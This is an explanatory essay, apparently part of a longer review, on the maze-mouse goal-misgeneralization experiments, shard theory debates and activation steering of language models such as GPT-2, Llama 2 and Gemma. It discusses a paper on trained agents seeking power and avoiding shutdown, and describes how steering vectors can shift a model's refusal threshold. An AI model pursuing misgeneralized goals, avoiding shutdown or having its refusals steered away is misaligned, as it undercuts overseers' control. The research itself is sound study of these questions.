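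A fairer comparison would train the Sokoban network on levels whose targets are always near the right-hand wall, then move the targets and use the probes to see where the planned routes end. If the routes led to the area near the wall in every level, the network would be a planner with one wrong goal. If they switched between that area and the targets depending on how close the targets were to the wall, it would be a planner with the contextual goals that shard theory describes.

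## Other explanations of the maze results

The Sokoban network might be a planner with one wrong goal, and several readers of the maze results suspected something similar of the mouse. They mostly accepted what Turner's group had measured but disagreed about its cause, and so about what a mouse with a different network or different training would do.

### One goal, badly learned

Commenting on the team's statistics of the mouse's behaviour, a sceptic suggested that the network was too weak to show how smarter agents decide. With enough training, a larger network might learn an explicit path-finding method such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route by working outwards from a starting point. The sceptic expected that, as performance improved, it would become simpler and more accurate to describe the mouse as finding cheese by picking moves for their consequences than to describe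 it in terms of shards.

Turner answered that the network was strong enough for its task. It reaches the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so does a version that Langosco and colleagues trained with a quarter of the channels in each layer. He also argued that an agent with shards can still choose its moves by predicting their consequences, though it lacks a search procedure that optimizes one objective in every situation.

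The sceptic then shifted from the network to its training, and predicted that even a slight change there would produce a pure cheese-finder. On this view the statistics describe a narrow and artificial case, because they matter only while the mouse often misses the cheese. The sceptic proposed several changes:

- Put the cheese on 25 fixed squares scattered over the whole maze. The training region also has 25 squares, so the network would see cheese in the same number of places.
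- Put it in either of two regions, one at the top right and one at the bottom right. The sceptic expected this mouse to reach the cheese in well over 69% of test mazes, the figure in the team's first post, and to do better than the network with n = 6.
- Use the existing network with n = 15, which the sceptic expected to reach the cheese more than 95% of the time.

Turner expected the mixed behaviour to survive many slight changes, but thought there was a good chance that the 25 scattered squares would produce something closer to an agent with a "global cheese-shard". For the network with n = 15, he pointed to a graph by Langosco and colleagues and wrote "Nice prediction!" But he had also found a few videos in which that mouse did not take the cheese and, as he remembered, went up and to the right.

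The n = 15 forecast is easy to satisfy, as the sceptic acknowledged, because the training region covers the whole of any maze up to 15 by 15 squares and still covers 36% of the largest mazes. A fair test would use only mazes larger than 15 by 15, with the cheese outside the training region.

Later retraining experiments support the sceptic's general point, because mice that trained with enough cheese in random places learned to seek it. The mixed behaviour therefore depends on narrow training.

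But this explains when such a mouse arises and explains little about how it behaves. A mouse with a single, poorly learned cheese goal should miss the cheese by wandering into dead ends. The n = 5 mouse mostly misses it by walking competently to the top right, and its choice varies systematically with the cheese's distance from the corner. The single-goal account has to add a second tendency to explain this behaviour.

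Turner's phrase "global cheese-shard" also creates a difficulty for shard theory. If a mouse that always takes the cheese has one global shard, and a mouse that sometimes takes it has two competing shards, no success rate can count against the theory. The places where the mouse fails would be more informative. If the pull of the cheese comes from past reward, a mouse trained with cheese on 25 scattered squares should succeed more often near those squares than far from them. A mouse that simply pursues cheese should do equally well everywhere, apart from the effect of path length.

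The sceptic asked Turner to predict where the mouse with two training regions would end up when it missed the cheese. His first guess was a path far to the right, either high or low. He thought a general tendency to go right was more likely than separate tendencies towards the two corners, but said he did not know. So Turner, one of shard theory's originators, did not get a definite prediction from it of how many shards a fairly simple training scheme would produce.

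Another commenter suggested comparing the internals of networks with small and large n, to see whether the mechanism changes abruptly as n grows. An abrupt change would suggest that a distinct cheese-finding method replaces the mixture, while a gradual one would fit shards whose strength depends on how much reward each has received.

### A stronger learning algorithm

The sceptic's preferred test was to train the mouse with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model learns to predict what will happen next, including the reward, and the actor learns from these predictions which moves to choose. The sceptic expected this mouse to master the training mazes sooner and then to find misplaced cheese more often, perhaps always.

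Turner, who had not read the paper closely, agreed about the faster learning but doubted that the mouse would always get the cheese. He thought that a cheese vector would probably work on such a mouse if its policy had the same convolutional design, and that there was a good chance of retargeting it through different channels. He said the case would be substantially different if Dreamer planned with its world model while playing. The sceptic replied that it does not. The actor takes the world model's current state as input and chooses a move.

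They then put rough numbers on the disagreement:

| How often the Dreamer mouse gets the cheese in test mazes | Sceptic | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Would bet at even odds | Would be somewhat surprised |
| More than 99% | About 20% likely | Would be very surprised |

This is a modest disagreement. Turner offered to study the algorithm and name his odds if the sceptic thought they disagreed enough to bet. He was also willing to bet against the sceptic's broader claim that a consequentialist description overtakes the shard description at or below human-level ability. The sceptic suggested a small bounty for anyone who ran the Dreamer experiment, since the code for the algorithm and the maze task is public. There is no sign that anyone has run it or that either bet was settled.

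The bettors would also need to specify which mazes count. The 69% baseline both sides used covers only mazes where the mouse must choose between two paths. If the mouse always reached the cheese in the other mazes, its success rate over the team's full later sample would be about 85%. A 90% success rate for Dreamer across all mazes could therefore be a small improvement.

In a May 2023 post, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, the sceptic argued for the forecast on the grounds that Dreamer's developers worked hard on a method for building reward maximizers, whereas Langosco and colleagues only needed an algorithm good enough to produce agents they could study. Turner doubted that such pressure from designers would be enough to produce policies that care about reward. He said he might still take the bet but had been busy.

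The sceptic's reason would be stronger if developers judged their methods by how agents behave in situations unlike training. A more efficient learner collects reward sooner, but in these mazes nearly all the evidence about the cheese comes from one corner. With n = 5 the cheese does move around within that corner region, so a better learner might distinguish the cheese from the corner more clearly.

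A Dreamer mouse that always took the cheese would show that reward training doesn't generally produce the mixture. It wouldn't change what the n = 5 mouse learned from PPO, and it would fall outside Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*, which covers only PPO and similar methods. The scope of that argument is disputed. The post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern argued to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments. The Dreamer experiment would be an easy one to contribute.

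### The design of the network

The distance effects might be explained without appealing to the agent's history of reward, because information spreads slowly across a convolutional network. When the cheese is near the mouse, the same filters cover both after a few layers, which leaves several more layers to compute a move that depends on both. But when the cheese is far away, the network can relate the two only near its final layers.

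Turner used similar reasoning when the sceptic asked about Dijkstra's algorithm. He thought explicit search was basically ruled out without a considerable change of design, because deep convolutional networks represent it very awkwardly. The network could use a cruder method, in which a signal spreads from the cheese along the open corridors, a little farther with each layer, much as filters in the Sokoban network extend a route square by square. The mouse would then go in the direction the signal came from. With only 15 layers, a signal from many steps away might never reach the mouse. Nobody has shown that the maze network works like this, but if it does, its design would explain why the number of steps to the cheese matters.

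The training mazes don't refute this idea. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, the mouse starts at least 40 steps from any training cheese and still reaches it, but it could do so by heading up and to the right until the cheese is close enough to detect.

The networks' design alone cannot explain the rest of the behaviour. All fifteen networks share one design, yet the one with n = 1 ignores cheese off its route and the one with n = 15 nearly always gets it. The design also doesn't explain why cheese near the corner is more attractive. Only the fully connected layer can weigh positions differently, and it learns those weights in training.

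A combined account is more promising. The network may have learned to respond to cheese in the parts of the picture where training cheese appeared, without representing the maze's corner. Positions in the picture are fixed, whereas finding the top-right square of a particular maze takes a calculation over the whole picture. The team's list of features included a rough check on this account, the cheese's distance from the bottom left of the full grid. That distance did not help predict the mouse's choice, but the cheese's distance from the maze's own top-right corner did.

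The check is too crude to rule the account out. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, so training cheese appeared along a diagonal strip from the centre to the top right, and distance from the bottom left is a poor measure of whether a position lies in that strip. An experimenter could draw a small maze off-centre, with cheese near the maze's top-right corner but in a part of the picture where training cheese never appeared. If the mouse stopped seeking the cheese there, the learned context would be a region of the image.

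The effects of the network's design and its reward history are harder to separate for the mouse's distance to the cheese, because every successful run ends with the mouse next to the cheese, so every training scheme reinforces moves towards nearby cheese. The experimenter would have to keep the mazes and change the network. In a network with attention, any part of the picture can exchange information directly with any other. If such a network, trained on the n = 5 mazes, also preferred nearby cheese, local message passing could not be the cause.

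### One scale of value

The team also considered the two-prize agent, which puts one fixed value on the cheese and another on the corner. Suppose the cheese is k steps from the decision square and worth V_c, the corner is m steps away and worth V_t, and γ is the discount factor per step. If the mouse chooses noisily but favours the higher discounted value, the probability p of choosing the cheese could follow

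log(p / (1 − p)) = β × [log(V_c / V_t) − (k − m) × log(1/γ)]

where β measures how strictly the mouse follows the values. In this formula, the maze affects the choice only through k − m, the difference between the two path lengths.

The formula has the same form as the team's regression, so the published weights can be used to test it. The team argued against such an agent using its least certain finding, the effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Its other results provide a better argument. One regression included both the steps from the decision square to the cheese, which is k, and the steps from the cheese to the corner, which is k + m because the path runs through the decision square. Together these determine k − m, so under the formula the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner should have added nothing to the prediction. Instead it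 had the largest weight, −2.181. Nonlinear effects could explain some of this, but the simple agent with two prizes fits the results poorly.

A richer function might do better. The team sketched one with four assumptions:

- On every turn the agent receives a value that grows as it gets closer to the top right.
- Being on the same square as the cheese adds a constant.
- The agent doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game.
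- It discounts the future.

This agent doesn't know that the game will end, so it expects to sit on the cheese indefinitely. Suppose a square is worth 10 points per turn minus its distance from the corner, plus 6 if it has the cheese. Cheese four squares from the corner then gives 12 points per turn, compared with 10 in the corner, so the agent goes to the cheese. Cheese nine squares away gives only 7, so the agent goes to the corner. A single fixed scale of value can therefore reproduce the strongest effect in the regressions.

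The number of steps is harder to fit. With the training discount of 0.999, and ignoring what the mouse collects on the way, the cheese would have to be about 180 steps farther away than the corner to cancel its advantage of 12 to 10, so the agent would need to discount much more steeply than the training algorithm did. Without noise, it would also switch abruptly from one destination to the other, whereas the team's impression was that closeness changes the mouse's choices smoothly.

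The team was somewhat sceptical that functions of this kind would hold up in a detailed comparison, but thought they deserved "a fair shot". It does not seem to have published such a comparison. The data would allow the function's few parameters to be fitted on one set of mazes, then tested on whether they predict the agent's behaviour in other mazes more accurately than the three distances, which achieved 82.4%.

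Whether such a function differs in substance from two shards depends on what may vary. Write the mouse's preference as

preference = w_c × (progress towards cheese) + w_t × (progress towards corner)

If the weights w_c and w_t are the same in every maze, the mouse has one scale with two terms. If they change with the maze, the formula describes two shards whose strength depends on context. The claim that the weights are constant can be tested. But if the weights may depend on anything, the formula can reproduce every policy, and the choice between the two descriptions is a matter of taste.

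The team gave two reasons for preferring shards. First, a utility function that fits the mouse's behavior might have to be "gerrymandered", setting the value of the cheese and the corner by an odd mixture of maze properties, while a description in terms of past reward would be shorter. This is a guess until somebody writes out both descriptions. Second, they weakly suspected that the mouse is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities within one maze change as it moves. The arrows can show this because they cover every square, whereas the regressions cover only the decision square.

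The two accounts make different predictions. An agent that values only the cheese and the corner, and discounts them at a constant rate, will not set out for the cheese and then turn back, except through noise, because each step brings the cheese closer and takes the corner farther away. But if the pull of the cheese depends on how close it looks, the pull will weaken as the mouse follows a corridor that first leads away from the cheese, and the mouse may turn round. An experimenter could collect mazes with such corridors and count how often the arrows inside them point back towards the decision square. Frequent reversals there, and few elsewhere, would be hard to reconcile with a fixed scale. An absence of reversals would weaken the case for "perceptual" activation.

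Turner also thinks that the network does not internally represent and optimize a reward function, and he offered to bet on it. He said his results are in "some (but not total and undeniable) tension" with the idea that it does. One commenter replied that an agent can act optimally for some reward function even if no part of it computes that function, just as an object conserves momentum even if someone labels it with the wrong momentum. Turner accepted this, but asked how strongly the hypothesis had predicted the mouse's behaviour compared with its rivals.

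### Goals that maximize training reward

Many discussions of trained agents start from the idea that training selects a goal whose pursuit would have earned the most reward. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define a "training-compatible goal set", the set of goals consistent with the rewards in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then ask how the agent would behave in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown.

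Turner presented the mouse as a counterexample. When the cheese is always on the top-right square, going to that square earns full reward, so training reward does not distinguish that goal from reaching the cheese. With n = 5, a mouse that goes to the top-right region has not yet reached the cheese, and Turner asked what it is supposed to do next. Going to the corner therefore does not maximize training reward, yet the network learned to do it. He concluded that the network had learned several goals, not all of which maximize reward on their own, rather than one goal compatible with its training.

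He is right about the corner goal on its own, but the mouse reached the cheese in practically every training maze, so its combined behaviour was very nearly compatible with training. Because the discount is so slight, a mouse that walks to the corner region and then looks for the cheese earns nearly as much reward as one that takes the shortest path. Pressure to maximize reward therefore does little to rule out a mixture of goals like the one Turner's group found.

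The result therefore counts mainly against a strict version of the idea, in which reward comes first and a network's other biases only break ties. The commenter who doubted that anyone holds this version argued that it implies training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its training data, which hardly anyone predicts.

The dispute with Krakovna and Kramar was about a different assumption, that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. Turner had contrasted his own forecast with this hypothesis. In a 13-by-13 maze, which has 97 free squares, a goal that favoured one square at random would favour the cheese about one time in a hundred.

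The reply in defence of the paper was that the compatible set was meant to support one prediction, about power-seeking, which holds for many goals, and not to predict behaviour in new situations generally. On a broader definition, motivations tied to things that accompanied reward would also count as training-compatible. That definition would cover the mouse's behaviour, but a set that includes whatever training happens to produce rules out very little. Turner then corrected himself, saying he had confused the claim that power-seeking follows from the assumptions with the claim that the assumptions are likely to hold, and that he disputed only the second. He still thought the overall probability of power-seeking was reasonably large.

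Longer training would help distinguish the views. If reward strictly came first, the tendency to head for the corner should fade with more training, however little reward it lost. In the related task with a dish, the wrong goal mostly persisted through much longer training, but nobody seems to have tried this with the n = 5 network.

The maze experiments cannot show whether the mouse wants reward itself, a question often confused with this one. *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. In the maze, the cheese and the reward always come together, so the mouse never faces that choice.

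### When every policy has contexts

Mini and colleagues reason that if features of the maze predict which goal the mouse pursues, the goal is probably "context-dependent, rather than chosen at random". Randomness is a weak alternative explanation, because a policy network computes its moves from a picture, so its behaviour is bound to vary with the picture, usually in a predictable way. Even a thermostat that heats below 18 degrees and cools above 24 has two contextually activated tendencies in this loose sense.

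One side of the dispute over Krakovna and Kramar's paper pressed Turner to say whether a shard is a policy, a utility function restricted to some contexts, or something else. That side said that the published accounts did not seem to rule out modelling shards as "contextually activated subagents with utility functions", and that the clearest summary of the theory had come from somebody outside Turner's team. Turner had written that it is better to be informal and right than formal and wrong, but he agreed that shard theory needed more precision and said he had proposed and carried out the maze project for that reason. He wanted to learn what motivational circuitry looks like in real networks, and thought the work had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of a "shard-based agent".

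By that standard, the project found signals that influence the mouse's choice but did not produce a rule for deciding when a set of computations counts as a shard.

The sceptic who proposed the Dreamer experiment argued in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* that the number of goals in a maze network might not be a meaningful question, because no system the sceptic had seen unambiguously had values or agency. Turner replied that he had been imprecise himself and planned to argue against calling policy networks "agents". Shard theory can do without the word, since a claim about which learned computations push the mouse toward which places doesn't depend on calling the mouse an agent.

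The theory makes a definite prediction when it restricts the contexts. In the team's formulation, the pull towards cheese is stronger the more the current situation resembles those in which moving towards cheese earned reward. A mouse trained with cheese in both the top-right and bottom-right regions should therefore lose interest as the cheese gets farther from the nearer of the two regions. If its interest depended only on the distance from the top right, or on neither region, the formulation would be wrong for that mouse. Regressions on the existing networks give some reason to doubt the formulation.

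The shard explanation would also be less plausible if researchers searched thoroughly and found no edit to the network that weakens its tendency to go to the corner without weakening its tendency to go to the cheese. This evidence would be stronger if the same search method found such an edit in a network built to have two separate tendencies.

Variation between copies of the same network would be a more direct problem. Turner holds that one can at least loosely predict an agent's goals from its reward schedule. Suppose an experimenter trained twenty networks with n = 5 that differed only in their random starting weights. If some became pure cheese-finders, others ignored the cheese and the rest behaved like the mouse that the group studied, the starting weights would explain most of the outcome, rather than the reward schedule. Turner mentioned in the comments that Ulisse Mini had retrained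 networks of the same design and found similar behaviour, but he gave no figures. The twenty-network experiment would take roughly 600 hours on one graphics processor.

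## From the cheese vector to steering language models

In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner wrote down what he called the algebraic value-editing conjecture. It holds that people can deeply change many of the properties that matter for an AI system's alignment, such as niceness or a tendency to deceive, without retraining the model. The method might be as simple as running the model on a prompt that elicits a nice answer and on one that doesn't, subtracting the second set of activations from the first, and adding the resulting "niceness vector" to its activations in later runs.

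In his post on the top-right vector, Turner illustrated the idea with a thought experiment. An experimenter records a person's neural activity while they watch television, and again while they watch television and smell a donut. The experimenter then subtracts the first recording from the second and adds the difference to the person's brain state at work, which should make them want a donut. Turner conceded that subtracting brain states may not make strict sense. Part of the appeal was the number of combinations. If an experimenter could add or subtract each vector, strongly or weakly, or leave it out, and the vectors did not interfere with each other, n vectors would give 5^n versions of one model, or almost ten million for ten vectors.

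### The forecast

Turner gave probabilities for three narrower claims and revised them twice in March 2023:

| Claim | At first | 4 March | 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It works at least as well as the edit that blinded the CoinRun agent to saws | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or modify a language model's values without further training | 60% | 35% | 65% |

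Turner lowered the figure for language models because several other vectors had failed in the maze. Five days later he raised it to 65% because of further results and related work he had learned about. One of those results was the top-right vector, which he had given only a 30% chance of working on the first attempt. According to Turner, the 65% was not based on his group's experiments with language models.

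In 2024 Turner wrote that the conjecture "seems true" and called it his most successful prediction ever, made on minimal evidence while many of his colleagues were incredulous. He deserves some credit, because he published his numbers before the results. But his 65% forecast gave the outcome only 1.3 times the probability that a 50% forecast would have. It stands out mainly against the views of colleagues who thought the idea would almost certainly fail, and they recorded few probabilities to compare with his.

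The forecast is also narrower than the conjecture. In March 2023 Turner was ambivalent about strong versions of the conjecture and wrote that whether the method would work well, deeply or reliably was "another question entirely". Later results support the narrower claim if a model's "values" include its tendency to write loving or angry text. The claim that simple vectors can deeply change a model's honesty or motives remains unproven.

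### Adding activations in GPT-2

Turner's group published its first results on a language model, GPT-2-XL, in May 2023, and a preprint followed in August. The model, which OpenAI had released in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of 1,600 numbers, and each of its 48 layers adds to those numbers. The final list for the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

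The method, activation addition, needs no training. As Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the experimenter does the following:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
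3. Subtract the second set from the first.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add a multiple of the difference to the activations of the first few tokens at that layer, and let the model finish.

In symbols, with h for the activations on the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ for those on the two contrasting prompts, and c for the coefficient,

h′ = h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

The cheese vector is made the same way, but from two pictures. In the group's best-known language-model example, the vector is "Love" minus "Hate", added before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. The unmodified model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

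The group chose this example from 30 attempts, mainly to find a striking contrast without swearing. For its other demonstrations, it showed the best of three attempts. It also searched for pairs of prompts that worked, so the examples show what the method can do but not how often it succeeds.

Both halves of the pair matter. Adding "Love" alone, with a coefficient of 10, produced rather unloving text. The activations for "Love" probably contain much that is unrelated to love, and subtracting the activations for another single word removes most of it.

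Several attempts to steer the model failed. About an hour of searching found no vector that made it write in French, and a vector from an instruction to follow the word "goose" with a special phrase produced babble. The method was also sensitive to details in ways that nobody could explain. "Anger" minus "Calm" made the model's output angry, but the lowercase version had little effect, although the two vectors were about the same size.

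The edits were often very large. With a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was almost ten times as large as the activations it was added to, yet the text stayed coherent. Turner's group noted that most programs would not give sensible results if someone added numbers to their memory partway through a run.

### What the GPT-2 tests measured

The group tested the method more systematically with a vector for weddings. It used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

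perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A good steering vector should lower the perplexity of text on its topic and leave the perplexity of other text unchanged. Turner and his co-authors sampled 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. The vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and hardly changed it on the others. When the model generated text with the vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of its completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without the vector. The vector also had a negligible effect on the model's answers on a general knowledge test.

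One worry was that adding the vector merely acts like inserting the word "weddings" into the prompt. The group compared the two on a small set of sentences about the wedding and shipping industries:

| Change | Perplexity on wedding sentences, relative to normal | Perplexity on shipping sentences, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Putting the word "weddings" before the text | 0.890 | 1.132 |

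The extra word made the model worse at predicting unrelated text and the vector did not, which is good evidence that the two differ. It doesn't show that steering works better than prompting, because nobody who wanted text about weddings would write such a prompt, as the group acknowledged.

The preprint adds tests closer to practical use on two newer models, OPT and LLaMA-3. In one test, the model continued web text and a program scored the continuations for toxicity. In the other, it continued film reviews, and the aim was to reverse their sentiment.

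| Measure | OPT | OPT with a prompt | OPT steered | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-3 steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Positive reviews continued negatively | 0.175 | 0.307 | 0.432 | 0.138 | 0.268 |
| Negative reviews continued positively | 0.445 | 0.365 | 0.564 | 0.417 | 0.669 |

Steering moved every score in the intended direction, but it reduced LLaMA-3's toxicity only slightly, and the steered reviews were 1.5 to 3 times less fluent. Turner and his co-authors write that only one method did better at turning positive reviews negative, and that it lost far more fluency. In their table, FUDGE also did better, scoring 0.532 with about the same loss of fluency as steered OPT, though its text was less relevant to the review.

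The results for prompting depend on the model. OPT's developers had not trained it to follow instructions, so it only continues text, and asking it to be less toxic made it more toxic.

### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts differs in more than the property the experimenter cares about. "Love" and "Hate", for example, also differ in how often people use them and in the words that usually follow. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, a group that included Turner, dealt with this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) by averaging over hundreds of pairs. In each pair, one text shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite, such as a factual answer and a made-up one:

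v = (1/N) × Σ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ)

If each difference is the wanted direction plus independent noise, averaging over N pairs divides the noise by the square root of N, so 400 pairs cut it to a twentieth. Rimsky and her co-authors also add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas activation addition changes only the first few tokens. They tested the method on Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational model, and published the work at the ACL conference in 2024. The method has since become a common starting point. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), for instance, applies it to refusal in versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

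Averaging removes random differences between the pairs but not systematic ones. Tom White ran into this problem in 2016 with a "smile vector" for an image generator, which he computed by subtracting the average of unsmiling faces from the average of smiling ones. Women smiled more often than men in the photographs he used, so the vector also made faces less masculine until he balanced the two groups. An honesty vector could likewise pick up length or politeness if the honest examples were longer or more polite.

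*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies another limit of the method, which adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. Suppose a model refuses a request when its activations measure more than 5 along a refusal direction. A harmless request measures 1 and a doubtful one 4. Adding 2 to both gives 3 and 6, so the model still answers the first but now refuses the second. An experimenter can avoid this by setting the measurement to a chosen value instead of adding to it, as the maze group did when it set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5.

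### The claim to credit

In May 2024 Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its language model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified an internal feature that represents it. Turner responded that he wanted to "claim the points" he had earned with his conjecture. He added that the maze and GPT-2 papers are under-cited and asked researchers to cite them where appropriate.

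The idea predates both papers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that taking a language program's vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". White's smile vector followed in 2016. The closest precedent came in 2022, when Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent, the method used to train networks, to search for a vector that would make a small version of GPT-2 produce a given sentence. They changed the sentiment of sentences by adding and subtracting such vectors, and Turner and his co-authors cite them for the term "steering vector".

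In 2023 Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention. They trained probes to find the attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, then shifted those heads' activations towards truth. Turner's group therefore claimed in May 2023 only that it was the first to steer a language model by adding activation vectors found without such optimization. Even this is debatable, because the preprint's own table of earlier work groups Li's method with activation addition as methods that take their vectors from differences between prompts. The two methods differ more in how many examples they need, which is dozens for Li's and two for activation addition.

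A "truth vector" had inspired the cheese vector, so the idea went from language models to the maze and back. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published representation engineering, a broader set of methods for finding and using such directions. Turner and his co-authors note that their own work came first, but that doesn't show that Zou's group built on it. For Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic found the bridge feature without contrasting prompts, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations down into many separate features.

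Later papers tend to credit several groups for steering. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) cites Li's group for steering towards factual answers, Turner's for steering away from toxicity and Subramani's for editing activation vectors. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites seven groups, including Turner's, for adding or fixing activations along a direction. Neither passage cites the maze paper.

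Turner's complaint is therefore stronger for the maze than for GPT-2. Researchers cite the GPT-2 work for showing how little the method needs. The maze paper arguably brought the technique to agents trained with reward, but anyone who wanted to steer a language model could have found the idea in earlier work on language.

### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues tested steering against the ordinary ways of controlling a model. They used two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights, both trained to follow instructions. The task was to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to everyday requests. They tried 500 concepts for each setting, with 144 training examples per concept.

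A language model then judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. An answer that fails completely on any point gets 0, so a steered model gets 0 if it ignores the question, even if it talks fluently about bridges. The table shows the scores at one layer of each model and the average over all four settings.

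| Method | Smaller model | Larger model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method that Wu's group designed | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
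| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

The method in the fifth row is closest to the work of Turner and Rimsky, because the average of many differences equals the difference between the two averages. It scored about a quarter as high as prompting, and it hardly improved with the larger model, while prompting improved greatly. Wu and colleagues call the result "sobering evidence of the current limitations of steering techniques".

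This does not contradict the GPT-2 preprint, in which steering beat prompting, because OPT couldn't follow instructions and the Gemma models could. As models get better at following instructions, a steering vector has to do something that prompting can't to be useful.

The benchmark doesn't cover such cases. It tests whether models can be made to mention things, which is what prompts do best, but not whether a vector still works when a user tries to argue the model out of its instructions. The concepts also came from automatic labels that, as Wu's group concedes, tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. A vector for honesty or caution might do better or worse than these scores suggest.

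The difference between average activations did better at detecting whether a text contained a concept. It was among the best methods, scoring 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored 0.940 at detection but only 0.098 at steering, so the direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one for steering a model toward it.

With every steering method that Wu and colleagues tested, the model followed requests less well as the edit got stronger. They point out that Anthropic researchers had found the same in 2024 when they tried to reduce social bias by turning features up or down. In 2025, other researchers tried several steering methods on models that the methods' inventors had not used, and found that how well the methods worked varied widely from model to model.

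### Following curved paths

A steering vector moves a model's activations in a straight line, which may sometimes take them away from any the model normally produces. When the mouse still behaved sensibly after strong edits, Turner wondered what had happened to the "manifold of usual activations", the curved region where a network's activations ordinarily lie.

*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a case in which the region matters. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The activations for the seven answers lay roughly on a circle, in the order of the week.

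A straight path from Monday to Friday fails because the activations halfway along it don't correspond to any day. The two days are three steps apart the short way round the circle, or about 154 degrees. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(77°), or about 0.22, from the centre, while every real day is at a distance of 1.

When Goodfire's researchers steered along the straight line, the model gave noticeable probability to words that are not days of the week. When they followed the circle, the most probable answer moved smoothly from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. They also searched for edits that would make the model's answers change in this orderly way, and the edits they found followed almost the same curve. They report similar results for months, letters and ages.

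These concepts have an obvious order, so the researchers knew what shape to look for. Nobody knows what shape honesty has in a model's activations, or whether it has one. But the method suggests why some vectors fail and strong edits do damage. A straight line may approximate the shape well over a short distance but poorly over a long one.

### What the success says about shard theory

Shard theory prompted the maze interventions. Julian Schulz, who gave feedback on the GPT-2 work, explained why the theory suggests that such edits should work. A network's weights store its general behaviour, and its activations hold information about the current situation. If an agent has several goals and the situation determines which are active, then the choice of goal is also information about the situation, so it should be found in the activations, where an experimenter can change it. Schulz added that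 it might be harder to give the agent a goal for which it has no shard.

This argument gives a reason to expect steering to work if shard theory is true, but successful steering doesn't establish shard theory, because an edit can also work by changing only how the network represents its situation. The cheese vector probably worked this way. "Love" minus "Hate" might likewise make GPT-2 continue the text as if it came from a love letter. Turner and his co-authors only speculate that steering changes a model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities."

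The main explanation for steering vectors is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If love has roughly the same direction across texts, adding that direction to the activations will make many texts more loving. This explanation doesn't require goals or reward, and it fits the word and smile vectors that researchers found years before anyone proposed shard theory. If shard theory and the linear representation hypothesis made a love vector equally likely, finding one would not be evidence for either over the other.

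GPT-2 is also unsuitable for testing the theory's central claim, about how reward produces goals, because it learned only by predicting text. Llama 2 Chat is a better subject, because Meta also trained it with reward based on human preferences. But the experiments on it did not compare models with different reward histories, so they do not show whether the reward determined what the vectors could do.

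Another difference is that a cheese vector works only for one place in the image, whereas the love vector works on prompts that have little in common with the two words it came from. Turner's forecast was right, but the maze results behind it may have had a different cause from the later success in language models. The wedding vector's effect levelled off as the coefficient rose, and subtracting the vector did little, which reminded the group of the top-right vector in the maze.

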